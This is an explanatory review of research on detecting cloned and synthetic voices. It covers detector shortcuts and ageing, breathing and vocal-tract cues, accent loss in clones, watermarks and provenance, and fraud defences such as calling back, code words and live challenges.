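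The paper also calls the detector's accuracy stable, because the figure for 2021 was 95.5%. But researchers first combined wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST in about 2022, so the earlier score almost certainly belongs to a different detector. The two figures suggest that developers can keep up by building new detectors, but they don't show how long one detector stays accurate.

### Silence and other shortcuts

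In 2021, Müller and colleagues found that human clips in the ASVspoof databases tended to have longer silences at the start and end than synthetic ones. A detector could score well by measuring the silence, without learning anything about the voice. King describes a later team that trimmed the silences from the training clips and got better results on the 2019 database.

The next year, *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* tested detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 on public recordings of politicians and celebrities. Error rates were roughly three to eleven times as high as on the original database, and many detectors did no better than guessing. Adding more training clips from the same database did not help, and the best detector's equal error rate stayed at about 33%. The extra clips came from the same underlying collection of voices, so they probably added little new information.

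The length of a silence depends on how researchers prepared the clips, but other shortcuts come from the generators. King describes a detector trained on human speech that had passed through neural codecs, like those in codec language models. The detector later detected speech from an unfamiliar generator that used such a codec. Evidently it had learned to recognise traces of the codec rather than mistakes in the speech.

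That shortcut will fail if ordinary calls also pass through neural codecs, which King considers possible. Other harmless processing already causes false alarms. *AUDDT* (2025) reports that a detector classified 82% of real recordings as fake after enhancement software had processed them.

A detector's shortcut, much like a folk cue, is a correlation that held for certain generators and certain human recordings, and it can weaken when either changes. In Brunswik's terms, training matches a detector's use of each trace to that trace's validity in the training clips, which may differ from its validity later.

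The main difference is that developers can measure a detector's errors on new clips and retrain it, whereas listeners rarely find out about their own mistakes. Shortcuts are harder to notice in a detector, though, because it outputs only a score, while a listener can report relying on breaths. Researchers had to compare the recordings to discover the problem with silence.

### Old detectors and new generators

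The best evidence of ageing comes from tests that keep the training data fixed and change the generator. In *Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race*, Mao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors trained only on ASVspoof 2019 against 17 generators, one at a time. The text-to-speech systems read the transcripts of audiobook recordings, and the original recordings served as the human clips. The table gives equal error rates for two detectors that combine wav2vec 2.0 with different classifiers, AASIST and SLS.

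| Generator | Year | With AASIST | With SLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastSpeech 2 | 2020 | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Grad-TTS | 2021 | 3.4% | 44.3% |
| YourTTS | 2022 | 28.6% | 5.5% |
| Matcha-TTS | 2023 | 35.9% | 48.4% |
| MaskGCT | 2024 | 45.2% | 24.9% |

Most of these results are much worse than those on a 2021 collection made for testing detectors, where both detectors had error rates below 3%. However, the errors don't rise steadily with the generator's age. The detector with AASIST did badly on the oldest system and well on the next one, while the detector with SLS did the reverse. Each seems to have learned traces that only some unfamiliar generators share. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026), which promotes a commercial detector, also reports that different designs fail on different kinds of generator.

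Still, all eight detectors did poorly on the newest generators. The lowest equal error rate was 25% on MaskGCT and 31% on FireRedTTS-1S, a system from 2025. One detector, RawBMamba, had a rate of 71% on FireRedTTS-1S. A rate above 50% means it tended to give the synthetic clips more human-like scores than the real ones. Reversing its verdicts would have made them more accurate, as it would for a listener relying on a folk cue that had reversed.

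ASVspoof 5, the 2024 collection whose contributors were trying to fool software, was easier for detectors. Mao and colleagues found equal error rates of 6.8% with AASIST and 1.7% with SLS. But SLS had a Cllr of 1.25 on the same clips, worse than the 1 that uninformative scores would get. Although it ranked the clips well, its scores would have misled anyone who took them as likelihood ratios. Recalibrating the scores could fix that without retraining the detector.

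Compression raised error rates less than some of the new generators did. The detector that combines wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST had an equal error rate of 0.8% on older synthetic speech sent over telephone and internet lines, and 2.9% on a collection compressed the way media files are. The second collection also contained many more generators, so compression can't account for the whole difference. AASIST without wav2vec 2.0 had much higher rates, 11.5% and 26.8%, so wav2vec 2.0 seems to make a detector more robust.

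### Age or unfamiliar recordings

*Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz, 2025) groups detection results by the year the synthetic speech was released. The data, from Kwok and colleagues, pair synthetic speech from more than 150 generators with nine kinds of human speech. The strongest of three detectors, all based on wav2vec 2.0, had low error rates on synthetic speech from 2019 and 2021, a modest rate for 2022 and a much higher one for 2024. Conversations, such as meetings and interviews, were harder to classify than speech read aloud.

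This looks like ageing, and a sudden drop fits the results better than a steady decline. But the years are when the collections were released, and a 2024 collection can contain older generators. The data cover only five generators for 2022, compared with 35 for 2024, and none for 2020 or 2023. The 2024 collections also include partly synthetic recordings, which may be hard to detect for reasons unrelated to age.

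Detectors can fail just as badly on speech from the same year as their training data. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Audio Deepfake Detection with Modular Statistical Transformations*, Thani, Singh and Singh (2026) trained a simple classifier on wav2vec 2.0 features from ASVspoof 2019. It was right 89% of the time on other clips from that database and 52% of the time on FoR, a collection from the same year. Statistical adjustments based on unlabelled FoR clips raised its accuracy on FoR to only 63%.

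A new generator can also be easy to detect if the recordings are familiar. In *Tracing and Relearning Detection Evidence in Text-to-Speech Systems*, Shin, Jung and colleagues (2026) took a detector trained on 2019 data and tested it on F5-TTS, one of the newer generators in the listening game. The equal error rate was 3% for voices from the collection that had supplied the detector's human training clips, although the speakers were different. It was 15% for audiobook voices and 35% for speeches in parliament. The detector and the generator were the same each time, so most of the apparent ageing in one test could disappear in another with different recordings.

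Newer generators themselves do seem to make detection harder. *AUDETER* (2025) reports that existing detectors were notably less accurate on more recent text-to-speech systems, though changes in the human speech also reduced their accuracy. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) reports that performance became 30 times worse on eight newer systems absent from the training data. The ratio is so large partly because the detector had been almost perfect before. For example, an error rate that rises 30-fold from 0.1% reaches only 3%.

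### Recordings that people had doubts about

Laboratory collections leave out much of what circulates online. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) gathered 56.5 hours of audio in 42 languages that users of social media and a free checking service flagged as possibly fake in 2024. They measured detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random synthetic clip as more likely to be fake than a random human one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

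| Detector | AUC on ASVspoof 2019 | AUC on the 2024 clips | AUC after further training on 2024 clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| RawNet2 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| P3, which uses a pretrained speech model | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |

The fall from the first column to the second combines the effects of newer generators, unfamiliar languages, background noise and people having picked out doubtful clips, so it can't be attributed to five years of ageing alone. Even after further training on 60% of the collection, the detectors were about seven percentage points less accurate on other languages than on English.

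The best of eight commercial detectors tested in December 2024 was right 89% of the time. That figure may be too high. When the researchers could not confirm from an outside source whether a clip was synthetic, they labelled it fake only if they heard signs of synthesis and at least two commercial detectors flagged it. Synthetic clips that commercial detectors tended to miss were therefore less likely to be included as fakes.

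Chandra and colleagues also conclude that the commercial detectors had not caught up with human analysts, whom they estimate to be at least 90% accurate. The estimate comes from how often one member of the team agreed with another's labels. The comparison is weak because two people can agree and both be wrong.

Commercial detectors have had two years to improve since then. A vendor's report, *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), cites a leaderboard that published results in May, June, August, September and October 2026. According to the October headline, 13 systems scored above 95%. A different company had led in September. Detectors can age and still score this high if companies keep updating them, so a buyer should ask when a detector was last trained on new generators as well as how it ranked.

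### What retraining can restore

When a detector starts to miss synthetic speech, the traces of synthesis may have vanished or changed into ones it hasn't learned. Shin and colleagues tested which had happened after an update to F5-TTS. The update raised the unchanged detector's equal error rate on audiobook voices from 15.5% to 19.4%. They then retrained the detector on about 2,600 human recordings by 20 speakers, with each recording paired with a synthetic version from the updated generator.

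Retraining with audiobook recordings cut the detectors' error rate on new speakers to 1.7%, and retraining with recordings from a different collection cut it to 7.5%. The retrained detectors also did better on the pre-update version of F5-TTS, which was not used in retraining. The synthetic speech evidently still contained detectable traces. By comparison, the short lesson with labelled clones barely improved listeners' accuracy.

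Retraining raised the detector's error rate on the 2022 recordings of politicians and celebrities from 7.5% to 10.7% with the audiobook material and to 9.5% with the other collection. Training a detector on a new generator can make it somewhat worse at detecting old ones, so developers have to keep testing it on both. The experiment covered only one generator and one design of detector.

Berisha and colleagues argue that retraining can't keep up in the long run. The number of situations a detector must handle is a product:

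situations = devices × rooms × types of compression × languages × generators × ...

Ten devices, ten rooms, ten types of compression and 50 generators make 50,000 combinations, and each new generator adds 1,000. The gap between what the training data cover and what they would need to cover has been called a "coverage debt".

The multiplication overstates the problem if a detector can apply what it learns in one situation to another. The retraining experiment shows that it can to some extent, since training on one collection more than halved the errors on another. But errors fell much further on voices from the same collection used for training, so the argument is partly right.

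As generators improve, some synthetic clips may become so similar to human speech that no amount of training would let a detector tell them apart. Every detector would then make some errors. Nobody knows how close current generators are to that point. A rising error rate in an old detector isn't good evidence that they have reached it, because retraining may bring the rate down again.

Another approach is to model human speech closely and flag everything else as suspect. King considers these one-class detectors promising because they depend less on examples from particular generators. However, the best of them still use synthetic clips in training, and this kind of detector could also flag unusual human voices.

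### False alarms and second opinions

Like folk cues, detectors produce mostly false alarms when synthetic calls are rare. If 1 call in 1,000 is synthetic and a detector misclassifies 5% of synthetic calls and 5% of human ones, then among 100,000 calls it flags 95 synthetic ones and 4,995 human ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged calls are synthetic. A stricter threshold might flag only 100 human calls but catch 60 of the 100 synthetic ones, so about 38% of the flagged calls would be synthetic.

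Having people listen to the flagged calls would still leave many false alarms. If the reviewers did as well as the game's players in 2026, and their errors were unrelated to the detector's, they would confirm 68 of the 95 synthetic calls that it caught at the first threshold and wrongly label about 1,800 human calls as synthetic. Only about 4% of the calls flagged by both the detector and a reviewer would be synthetic.

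Müller and Choong suggest sending people only the clips the detector is uncertain about. For a clip that is equally likely to be human or synthetic, a typical player's answer would be useful but far from decisive, since "fake" would raise the chance that the clip is synthetic from 50% to 66% and "real" would lower it to 31%.

The gain would be smaller if people and detectors struggled with the same clips, and Sun and colleagues describe conflicting evidence on whether they do. In the first listening game, people and software failed on similar types of generator, but Warren and colleagues found that they made different kinds of errors. These findings can both be true. Codec language models were hard for both people and software in 2026, but among clips from the same type of generator, each may still catch some that the other misses.

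People can contribute more by checking what the sound doesn't reveal, such as whether the caller's story is true. Berisha and colleagues recommend using a detector to trigger further checks, not to approve a payment or confirm an identity. An out-of-date detector does the most harm when staff treat a result of "human" as permission to proceed. If 1% of calls are synthetic and all come from a generator on which the detector has an equal error rate of 45%, a "human" result lowers the chance that the caller is synthetic only from 1% to about 0.8%.

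## Which signals might last

Folk cues and automated detectors both fail when new generators stop leaving the traces they depend on. But some traces should be harder to remove than others, and some checks don't depend on how natural the voice sounds. The table sorts the main traces and checks by what would have to change for each to stop working.

| Signal | What would make it stop working |
|---|---|
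| Missing or odd breaths | Generators learn breathing from longer, unedited recordings |
| Sounds that no human throat could make | Generators imitate the waveform more closely |
| Loss of a person's accent or habits | Cloning systems train on more varied speakers and copy more from the sample |
| Rough voices that come out too clear | Developers start to value a faithful copy over a clear one |
| Watermark | The developer leaves it out, or somebody damages it |
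| Signed record of origin | Somebody steals a signing key, or records a fake with a trusted device |
| Calling back on a known number | A fraudster takes control of the number |
| Code word or shared memory | The secret leaks |
| Unusual task, such as whispering | Generators learn to perform it during a live call |

### Breathing

Unlike speech generators, people have to breathe to speak. Layton, de Andrade and colleagues (2024), in *Every Breath You Don't Take*, trained software to find breaths in podcasts, then ran it on audio versions of news articles from outlets that used either human readers or text-to-speech. For each recording, they calculated the breaths per minute, the average breath length and the average gap between breaths. A simple classifier using these three numbers labeled all 232 test recordings correctly. A large detector built on wav2vec 2.0 labeled nearly all of them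 synthetic, and after retraining it labeled them all human.

The perfect score is limited evidence about synthetic speech in general, because the recordings came from only four outlets, two with synthetic voices and two with human readers. No outlet supplied both training and test recordings. The test therefore seems to have compared one outlet's synthetic voices with another outlet's human readers. News sites also tend to use established voices instead of the newest ones. Layton and colleagues expected their method to get worse once synthetic speech contained frequent breaths.

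Some synthetic speech now contains breaths, so their quality matters more than their presence. *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (2026) examined which parts of a recording influenced three detectors. It reports that natural breaths often pushed the detectors towards "human", while abrupt or distorted ones pushed them towards "synthetic".

Staněk, Frič and colleagues (2026), in *An Initial Study of Physiological Markers for Deepfake Speech Detection*, combined 14 measures of breathing with 22 measures of voice and timing. Their best equal error rate was 21.4%, and it was 32.8% on two collections left out of training. In their simpler model, frequent breaths counted as evidence of a human but long breaths counted as evidence of synthesis, a difference that a listener reassured by any audible breath would miss.

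The result for long breaths may not hold elsewhere. Some of the collections contained only synthetic speech, so the model may have learned to recognise the collections. It also gave large weights in opposite directions to two overlapping measures of how loudness flutters, which is a reason not to read much into any single weight. *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of signs that experts had labelled by hand, in which problems with pitch and audio quality, not breathing, mattered most.

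Breathing patterns also take time to observe. Layton and colleagues cite a rate of 8 to 14 breaths a minute in speech, or one every four to eight seconds, and Staněk and colleagues used only recordings of at least 14 seconds. Voice conversion is a further problem because it can carry over the breathing of the person whose speech it converts.

No physical limit prevents a speech generator from producing convincing breathing. People plan their breathing around what they are about to say, which makes it hard to imitate, but developers can overcome this with better models and training data.

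### The shape of the vocal tract

A person's throat, tongue and lips can form only certain shapes, and each shape strengthens some frequencies and weakens others. In *Who Are You (I Really Wanna Know)?* (2022), Blue, Warren and colleagues used the sound of speech to estimate the shape of the vocal tract that would produce it. They treated the tract as a row of short tubes and estimated the width of each one as the speaker moved between two speech sounds. For the syllable "doh", the synthetic speech implied a vocal tract about the size of a drinking straw.

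In a test with 249 speakers, Blue and colleagues' detector missed only one synthetic voice and wrongly flagged 2.5% of the human ones. However, all the synthetic speech came from one open-source program, and the measurements that worked on it failed on nine clips from Lyrebird, a commercial system. They then looked for new measurements in the Lyrebird clips, and all 136 sound pairs they could compare separated real speech from synthetic. They chose and tested these measurements on the same few clips, so this is only weak evidence that the method can adapt to each new generator.

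Blue and colleagues argue that a generator is very unlikely to learn human anatomy by chance. They estimated that training one to evade their detector would take at least 26 times as long as normal training, or more than 130 days. That may have discouraged an attacker in 2022, but the training time depends on the hardware and the generator.

The argument from anatomy also has a gap. Anatomy limits the sounds a person can make, but a computer can output any of those sounds without modeling a throat. If a generator's waveforms are close enough to human ones, the tube calculation will give human shapes, even if the developers have never heard of the test.

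Generators have not reached that point. Bhyravajjula, Pandey and Tang (2026) found in *An evaluation study of consonants in synthetic speech* that consonants such as "s" and "f" still separated people from three recent cloning systems, with an AUC of 0.95. But classifiers trained on these consonants in one collection did worse than chance on another. An undated student poster, Wilkerson's *Audio Deepfake Detection using Reflection Coefficient Vocal Tract Modeling*, reports almost perfect detection of recent codec-based speech using a tube model of the vocal tract, again with training and test speech from the same collection. Physical oddities may therefore persist for some time, but an examiner who has learned to recognise them in one generator may miss them in the next.

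### Accent and personal habits

Cloning can also remove distinctive features of a person's speech. For *Voice “Cloning” is Style Transfer*, Zhou, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) recruited 86 people in the United States from 22 language backgrounds, none of whom spoke English as a first language. Their accents ranged from none, by their own account, to strong. Each person read a standard nine-sentence passage, and 699 clips remained after the researchers removed misread sentences.

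They cloned the voices with ElevenLabs V3, Chatterbox and Coqui-XTTS. Each system received one sentence as its sample and generated the next sentence in the passage, so it couldn't copy how the speaker had said those words. Then 177 Americans who spoke only English rated the originals and clones from 1 to 5, in random order and without knowing which were which.

The raters found the clones warmer, more authoritative, more humanlike and more like native English than the originals. They also thought the clones sounded more like customer service. They said they would trust a clone's answers more and be more comfortable having an intimate conversation with it. Accent-recognition results shifted towards American, British and similar accents after cloning, and the software placed every Coqui-XTTS clone in that group.

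Zhou and colleagues then tested how distinct the voices were from one another. They trained two kinds of classifier to identify 43 of the speakers from five sentences each and tested them on each speaker's other four sentences. They did this once with the original recordings and once with the clones.

| Measure | Originals | Clones |
|---|---|---|
| Average warmth rating | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Average clip length | 5.11 seconds | 4.92 seconds |
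| Speaker correctly identified, random forest classifier | 85% | 53% |
| Speaker correctly identified, support vector machine | 80% | 55% |
| Women mistaken for men | 7.4% | 17.2% |
| Men mistaken for women | 2.9% | 9.3% |

Guessing would identify about 2% of the speakers, so the clones kept a good deal of each person's identity. Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall to voices becoming more alike. Inconsistency among each speaker's clones could also explain part of it, because each clone came from a different sample sentence, while the speaker's real sentences came from one recording session.

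A further experiment supports the idea of a systematic pull. The researchers fed Chatterbox's output back into it for 50 rounds. The voices drifted in a common direction, which random copying errors would not be expected to cause, and their pitch rose. The overall spread between them also shrank by about 8%, though the exact figure means little because the measure depends on the single most distant speaker.

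The higher ratings for human-likeness seem to conflict with Lavan and colleagues' finding that listeners judged clones and real voices to be human about equally often. But the two studies asked different questions. Zhou and colleagues deliberately left "humanlike" vague, and suspect that raters associated it with fluent, standard English. The original speakers in their study were also non-native, and monolingual American raters may have rated them lower for that.

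This change would tend to mislead a stranger, because the clone sounds better than the person. A friend might notice that a familiar accent had faded, as one Spanish listener noticed an Andalusian celebrity speaking Castilian.

Software may be able to detect diluted accents without knowing the speaker. *Synthetic speech detection in Brazilian Portuguese through accent-related features* (2026) describes a model of how regional features vary in natural speech, built without any synthetic examples. Synthetic voices often fell outside the normal range and switched between regional features more often within an utterance than natural voices did. The AUC was 0.74, rising to 0.94 after the data was transformed with t-SNE. Because t-SNE is usually used to arrange a fixed set of data for plotting, the lower figure is probably a better guide to performance on new recordings.

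Clones do not always lose accents, although Zhou and colleagues saw the same changes with samples of about 37 seconds and with different settings. Patti Adank of University College London and Han Wang of the University of Roehampton gave ElevenLabs nearly six minutes of speech from each of ten people from different regions of England. *AI voice clones are easier to understand in noisy environments* (Dolan, 2026) reports that listeners rated the clones' regional accents as slightly stronger than the originals'. The loss evidently depends on the accent, the system or the amount of speech, which suggests a gap in data more than a permanent limit.

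Habits such as a favourite greeting or a way of telling a story are partly independent of the voice. With text-to-speech, an impostor must know about these habits to include them in the script. With voice conversion, the listener hears the impostor's own habits. A person's habits may therefore remain a useful signal for longer than their accent, but anyone with enough of the person's messages or recordings could learn them.

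### Rough voices and clear clones

Dysphonia is a disorder that makes a voice rough, strained or breathy. In *Exploring Dysphonic Artificial Intelligence Voice Cloning for Speech Intelligibility in Noise*, Bottalico, Nudelman and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of six people with dysphonia and six with healthy voices. When 64 listeners heard the speech in noise, they understood 35.5% of what the men with dysphonia said and 66.5% of their clones' speech, so the cloning system had in effect removed much of the disorder.

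The team's plain-language summary, *Can Artificial Intelligence Accurately Clone Dysphonic Voices?*, reports that the commercial system received about a minute of speech from each person. Listeners who heard sentences in pairs found it easier to pick out clones of dysphonic voices than clones of healthy voices.

But an earlier abstract from much the same group, *Evaluating AI-Generated Speech for Intelligibility Analysis in Dysphonic and Non-Dysphonic Speakers*, concluded that clones could retain breathiness and hoarseness. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Synthetic Voice Detection with Dysphonic Speakers*, Romero, López-Jareño and colleagues (2025) played 26 Spanish listeners 80 clips, one at a time, half of them ElevenLabs clones. When the Spanish voices were severely dysphonic, the listeners did little better than guessing at which clips were cloned.

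Mild dysphonia made the Spanish listeners more likely to answer "human". They recognised 75% of the mildly dysphonic human voices, compared with 62% of the healthy ones, but they also mistook more of the clones for human, so their ability to tell the two apart hardly changed. Bottalico and colleagues' listeners may have done better because they heard sentences in pairs, and could compare the clone with the real hoarse voice and notice that it was too clear.

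Clones of healthy voices can be unusually clear too. Adank and Wang played 80 listeners recordings of their ten speakers and the clones in steady background noise. The listeners recognised 54.1% of the human speakers' words and 67.5% of the clones'. AIP, the study's publisher, says the advantage persisted with older listeners, with Americans and with a filter that imitates a cochlear implant.

Adank and Wang have not established the cause. Dolan reports that the clones lacked the tiny irregularities in pitch and loudness found in natural voices. According to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *AI Voices Outperform Human Speech in Noisy Environments*, a statistical model correctly classified 79.4% of the voices from acoustic measurements. Listeners who heard both versions of a sentence picked the human 70.4% of the time (a d' of about 0.76).

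Roughness is not inherently hard to generate. Cloned voices may stay too smooth mainly because most customers prefer a clear voice. Someone who is losing their speech and wants to preserve their voice might prefer a faithful copy, so some developers have a reason to reproduce the roughness.

### A limit on every detector

If all these differences keep shrinking, a mathematical limit applies to whatever remains. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues derived it for written text in *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?* (2023), but the proof works for any kind of data:

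AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV - TV²/2

AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the detector's threshold changes. TV, the total variation distance between the distributions of the two kinds of speech, is the largest gap between hit rate and false-alarm rate that any rule could achieve. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

The formula follows from that definition. The hit rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most TV, and it can't exceed 1. The highest possible curve therefore starts at a hit rate of TV, climbs in a straight line to 1, and stays there. The area under it is 1/2 + TV - TV²/2.

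If the total variation distance (TV) between human and synthetic speech is 0.2, the AUC is at most 0.5 + 0.2 - 0.02 = 0.68. A detector that wrongly flags 10% of human clips can catch at most 30% of synthetic ones. On an even mix of clips, nobody can be right more than 60% of the time. These limits apply to listeners, phoneticians and software, whether they rely on breaths, vowels or a cue not yet discovered. Sending both kinds of speech through the same telephone line can't raise TV and may lower it.

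A detector's hit rate minus its false-alarm rate gives a minimum for the total variation distance (TV) between real and synthetic speech. Staněk and colleagues reported an equal error rate of 21.4%, which means a hit rate of 78.6% and a false-alarm rate of 21.4%, so TV was at least 0.57 for their recordings. Some of that gap may come from differences between the collections of recordings rather than between the voices.

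Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues gave the main reply in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023). Unless the total variation distance (TV) between human and synthetic samples is exactly 0, longer or repeated samples make detection easier. Suppose a rule catches 60% of synthetic clips and wrongly flags 40% of human ones. It is right 60% of the time on one clip, but a majority vote over 25 independent clips from the same source would be right about 85% of the time.

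Twenty-five sentences from one caller are not independent evidence, because they share a voice, a microphone and a phone line. If a real person has an unusually smooth voice, a detection rule may wrongly flag nearly every sentence, and a longer call will only make the listener more confident of the wrong answer. Recordings from different days would help more than a longer call, but a fraud victim rarely has them.

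Knowing the speaker can also help. Clones of one woman's voice may differ clearly from her own recordings even if synthetic speech in general overlaps almost completely with human speech. Sun and colleagues point out that the length of the vocal folds and the shape of the vocal tract give each voice its individual character. Comparing a clip with her real speech can reveal differences that are lost when many speakers are pooled.

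### Watermarks and signed records

A watermark is a faint pattern that the generator deliberately adds to synthetic speech, so checking for it doesn't depend on any flaw in the voice. Matching software looks for the pattern, which people shouldn't be able to hear.

A watermark can identify synthetic speech only if the developer has added one and the listener has the matching software. Chatterbox, one of the systems in the study by Zhou and colleagues, adds a watermark, but its code is open source, so anyone who can edit it can turn that step off. Heavy compression or added noise can also damage a watermark. *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI models?* (Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested nine schemes and found that none withstood every kind of distortion.

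Finding a watermark is strong evidence of synthesis, though someone could add one to a real recording to discredit it. The absence of a watermark proves little. Suppose that 70% of synthetic clips have a readable mark and no human clips do. If the two kinds are equally common, the absence of a mark lowers the chance that a clip is synthetic from 50% to 23%. But fraudsters can choose generators without watermarks. If only 5% of their clips have a mark, its absence lowers the chance to 49%.

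Signed provenance documents where a recording came from. A recorder or editing program attaches a record of what it did and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and changing the signed content makes the check fail. C2PA, a standard backed by several large technology companies, covers this process for images, video and audio.

Most recordings have no provenance record, and many apps remove the record when people share a file. A valid signature also doesn't make the content true. If a trusted recorder captures a cloned voice playing through a loudspeaker, it will correctly sign the result as a recording. Provenance labels help only if people act on them, and they had no overall effect on listeners in Erscoi and Kinnunen's experiment.

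An ordinary phone call doesn't carry this kind of record for the voice. American phone companies sign caller numbers under STIR/SHAKEN, which helps show whether a caller is entitled to use the displayed number. It doesn't show who is speaking or whether the voice is synthetic.

The EU's AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for its labelling duties. Companies that provide speech generators must mark the output in a form that software can read. Organisations that use AI to produce deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial, with some exceptions, such as for law enforcement. Providers must also make sure that people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks, so their deadline depends on the final form of that change.

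These duties should make labels more common in advertising, customer service and entertainment. They will do much less to prevent fraud, because criminals won't disclose what they are doing and can use software that doesn't mark its output.

### Calling back and code words

Calling back relies on the phone network instead of the voice. A fraudster can fake the number on the victim's screen, but when the victim hangs up and dials the real number, the call normally goes to its owner. The method works for anyone whose number the victim already has or can find without the caller's help.

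Calling the relative back fails if the fraudster has stolen the relative's phone or taken over the number, and it is inconclusive if the relative doesn't answer. A fraudster can also insist that there is no time to hang up, or supply a number for the victim to call. Official advice to call back is well reasoned, but there is little direct evidence of how often frightened people follow it.

*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), a study listed by the German security research centre CISPA, tested the kind of scam that such advice must counter. The researchers recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends. One person in each pair volunteered their voice for cloning, and the other received a scam call in that voice from the volunteer's number. The combination of a cloned voice and a familiar number was highly persuasive, and participants thought it would work especially well in a supposed family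 emergency.

The study has no comparison group, and seven recipients are too few to estimate how often such calls succeed. It is more useful for showing how people reason. A familiar number can make a familiar voice seem genuine, although a fraudster may have faked both. Participants saw code words as the only immediate defence, but the experiment didn't test whether code words work.

A code word shouldn't go out of date the way a robotic tone did, because improvements in generators can't reveal a secret that the voice clone doesn't contain. It protects only people who agreed on a word beforehand and can remember it under stress. It can fail if the word is easy to guess, if someone has posted it online, or if the person answering says it first to test the caller.

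In an invented example, real relatives remember the family's code word 80% of the time and impostors guess it 1% of the time. The right word then multiplies the odds that the caller is a real relative by 80. Because real relatives sometimes forget, a wrong answer multiplies the odds of an impostor by only about five. A family therefore needs a second check, such as calling back, for someone who can't remember the word.

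### Live challenges

A listener can also ask the caller to do something unexpected. Some of these requests, such as whispering or clapping while talking, test the speech generator. In *PITCH* (2024), Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues tested 20 such tasks on voice-cloning systems. On a difficult set of responses, people were right about 73% of the time and software about 88%.

Unexpected tasks, such as asking a caller to whisper, can go out of date like any other audible sign. If the request becomes common, developers can train on whispering. A real caller may also refuse, or sound strange because of the phone line. The tasks still stop a fraudster from relying on prerecorded answers.

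Questions about shared experience check what a caller knows rather than how the caller sounds. In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that a Ferrari executive became suspicious of a caller who sounded like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. Such questions also work against human impostors. They fail if the answer is on social media or in a stolen email account, and a real friend may have forgotten the answer.

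Other researchers check the speaker's body. *VoxAnchor* (2026) describes a radar sensor that measures vibrations in the throat. A throat vibrates mainly at the basic frequency of the voice, while a loudspeaker vibrates with the whole sound, including the high frequencies. The system accepted more than 97% of genuine users, fewer than 5% of replayed recordings and almost no synthetic speech, with the loudspeaker 25 centimetres away. It could protect a device that people speak to directly, but not someone answering an ordinary phone call, because the sensor has to be near the person talking.
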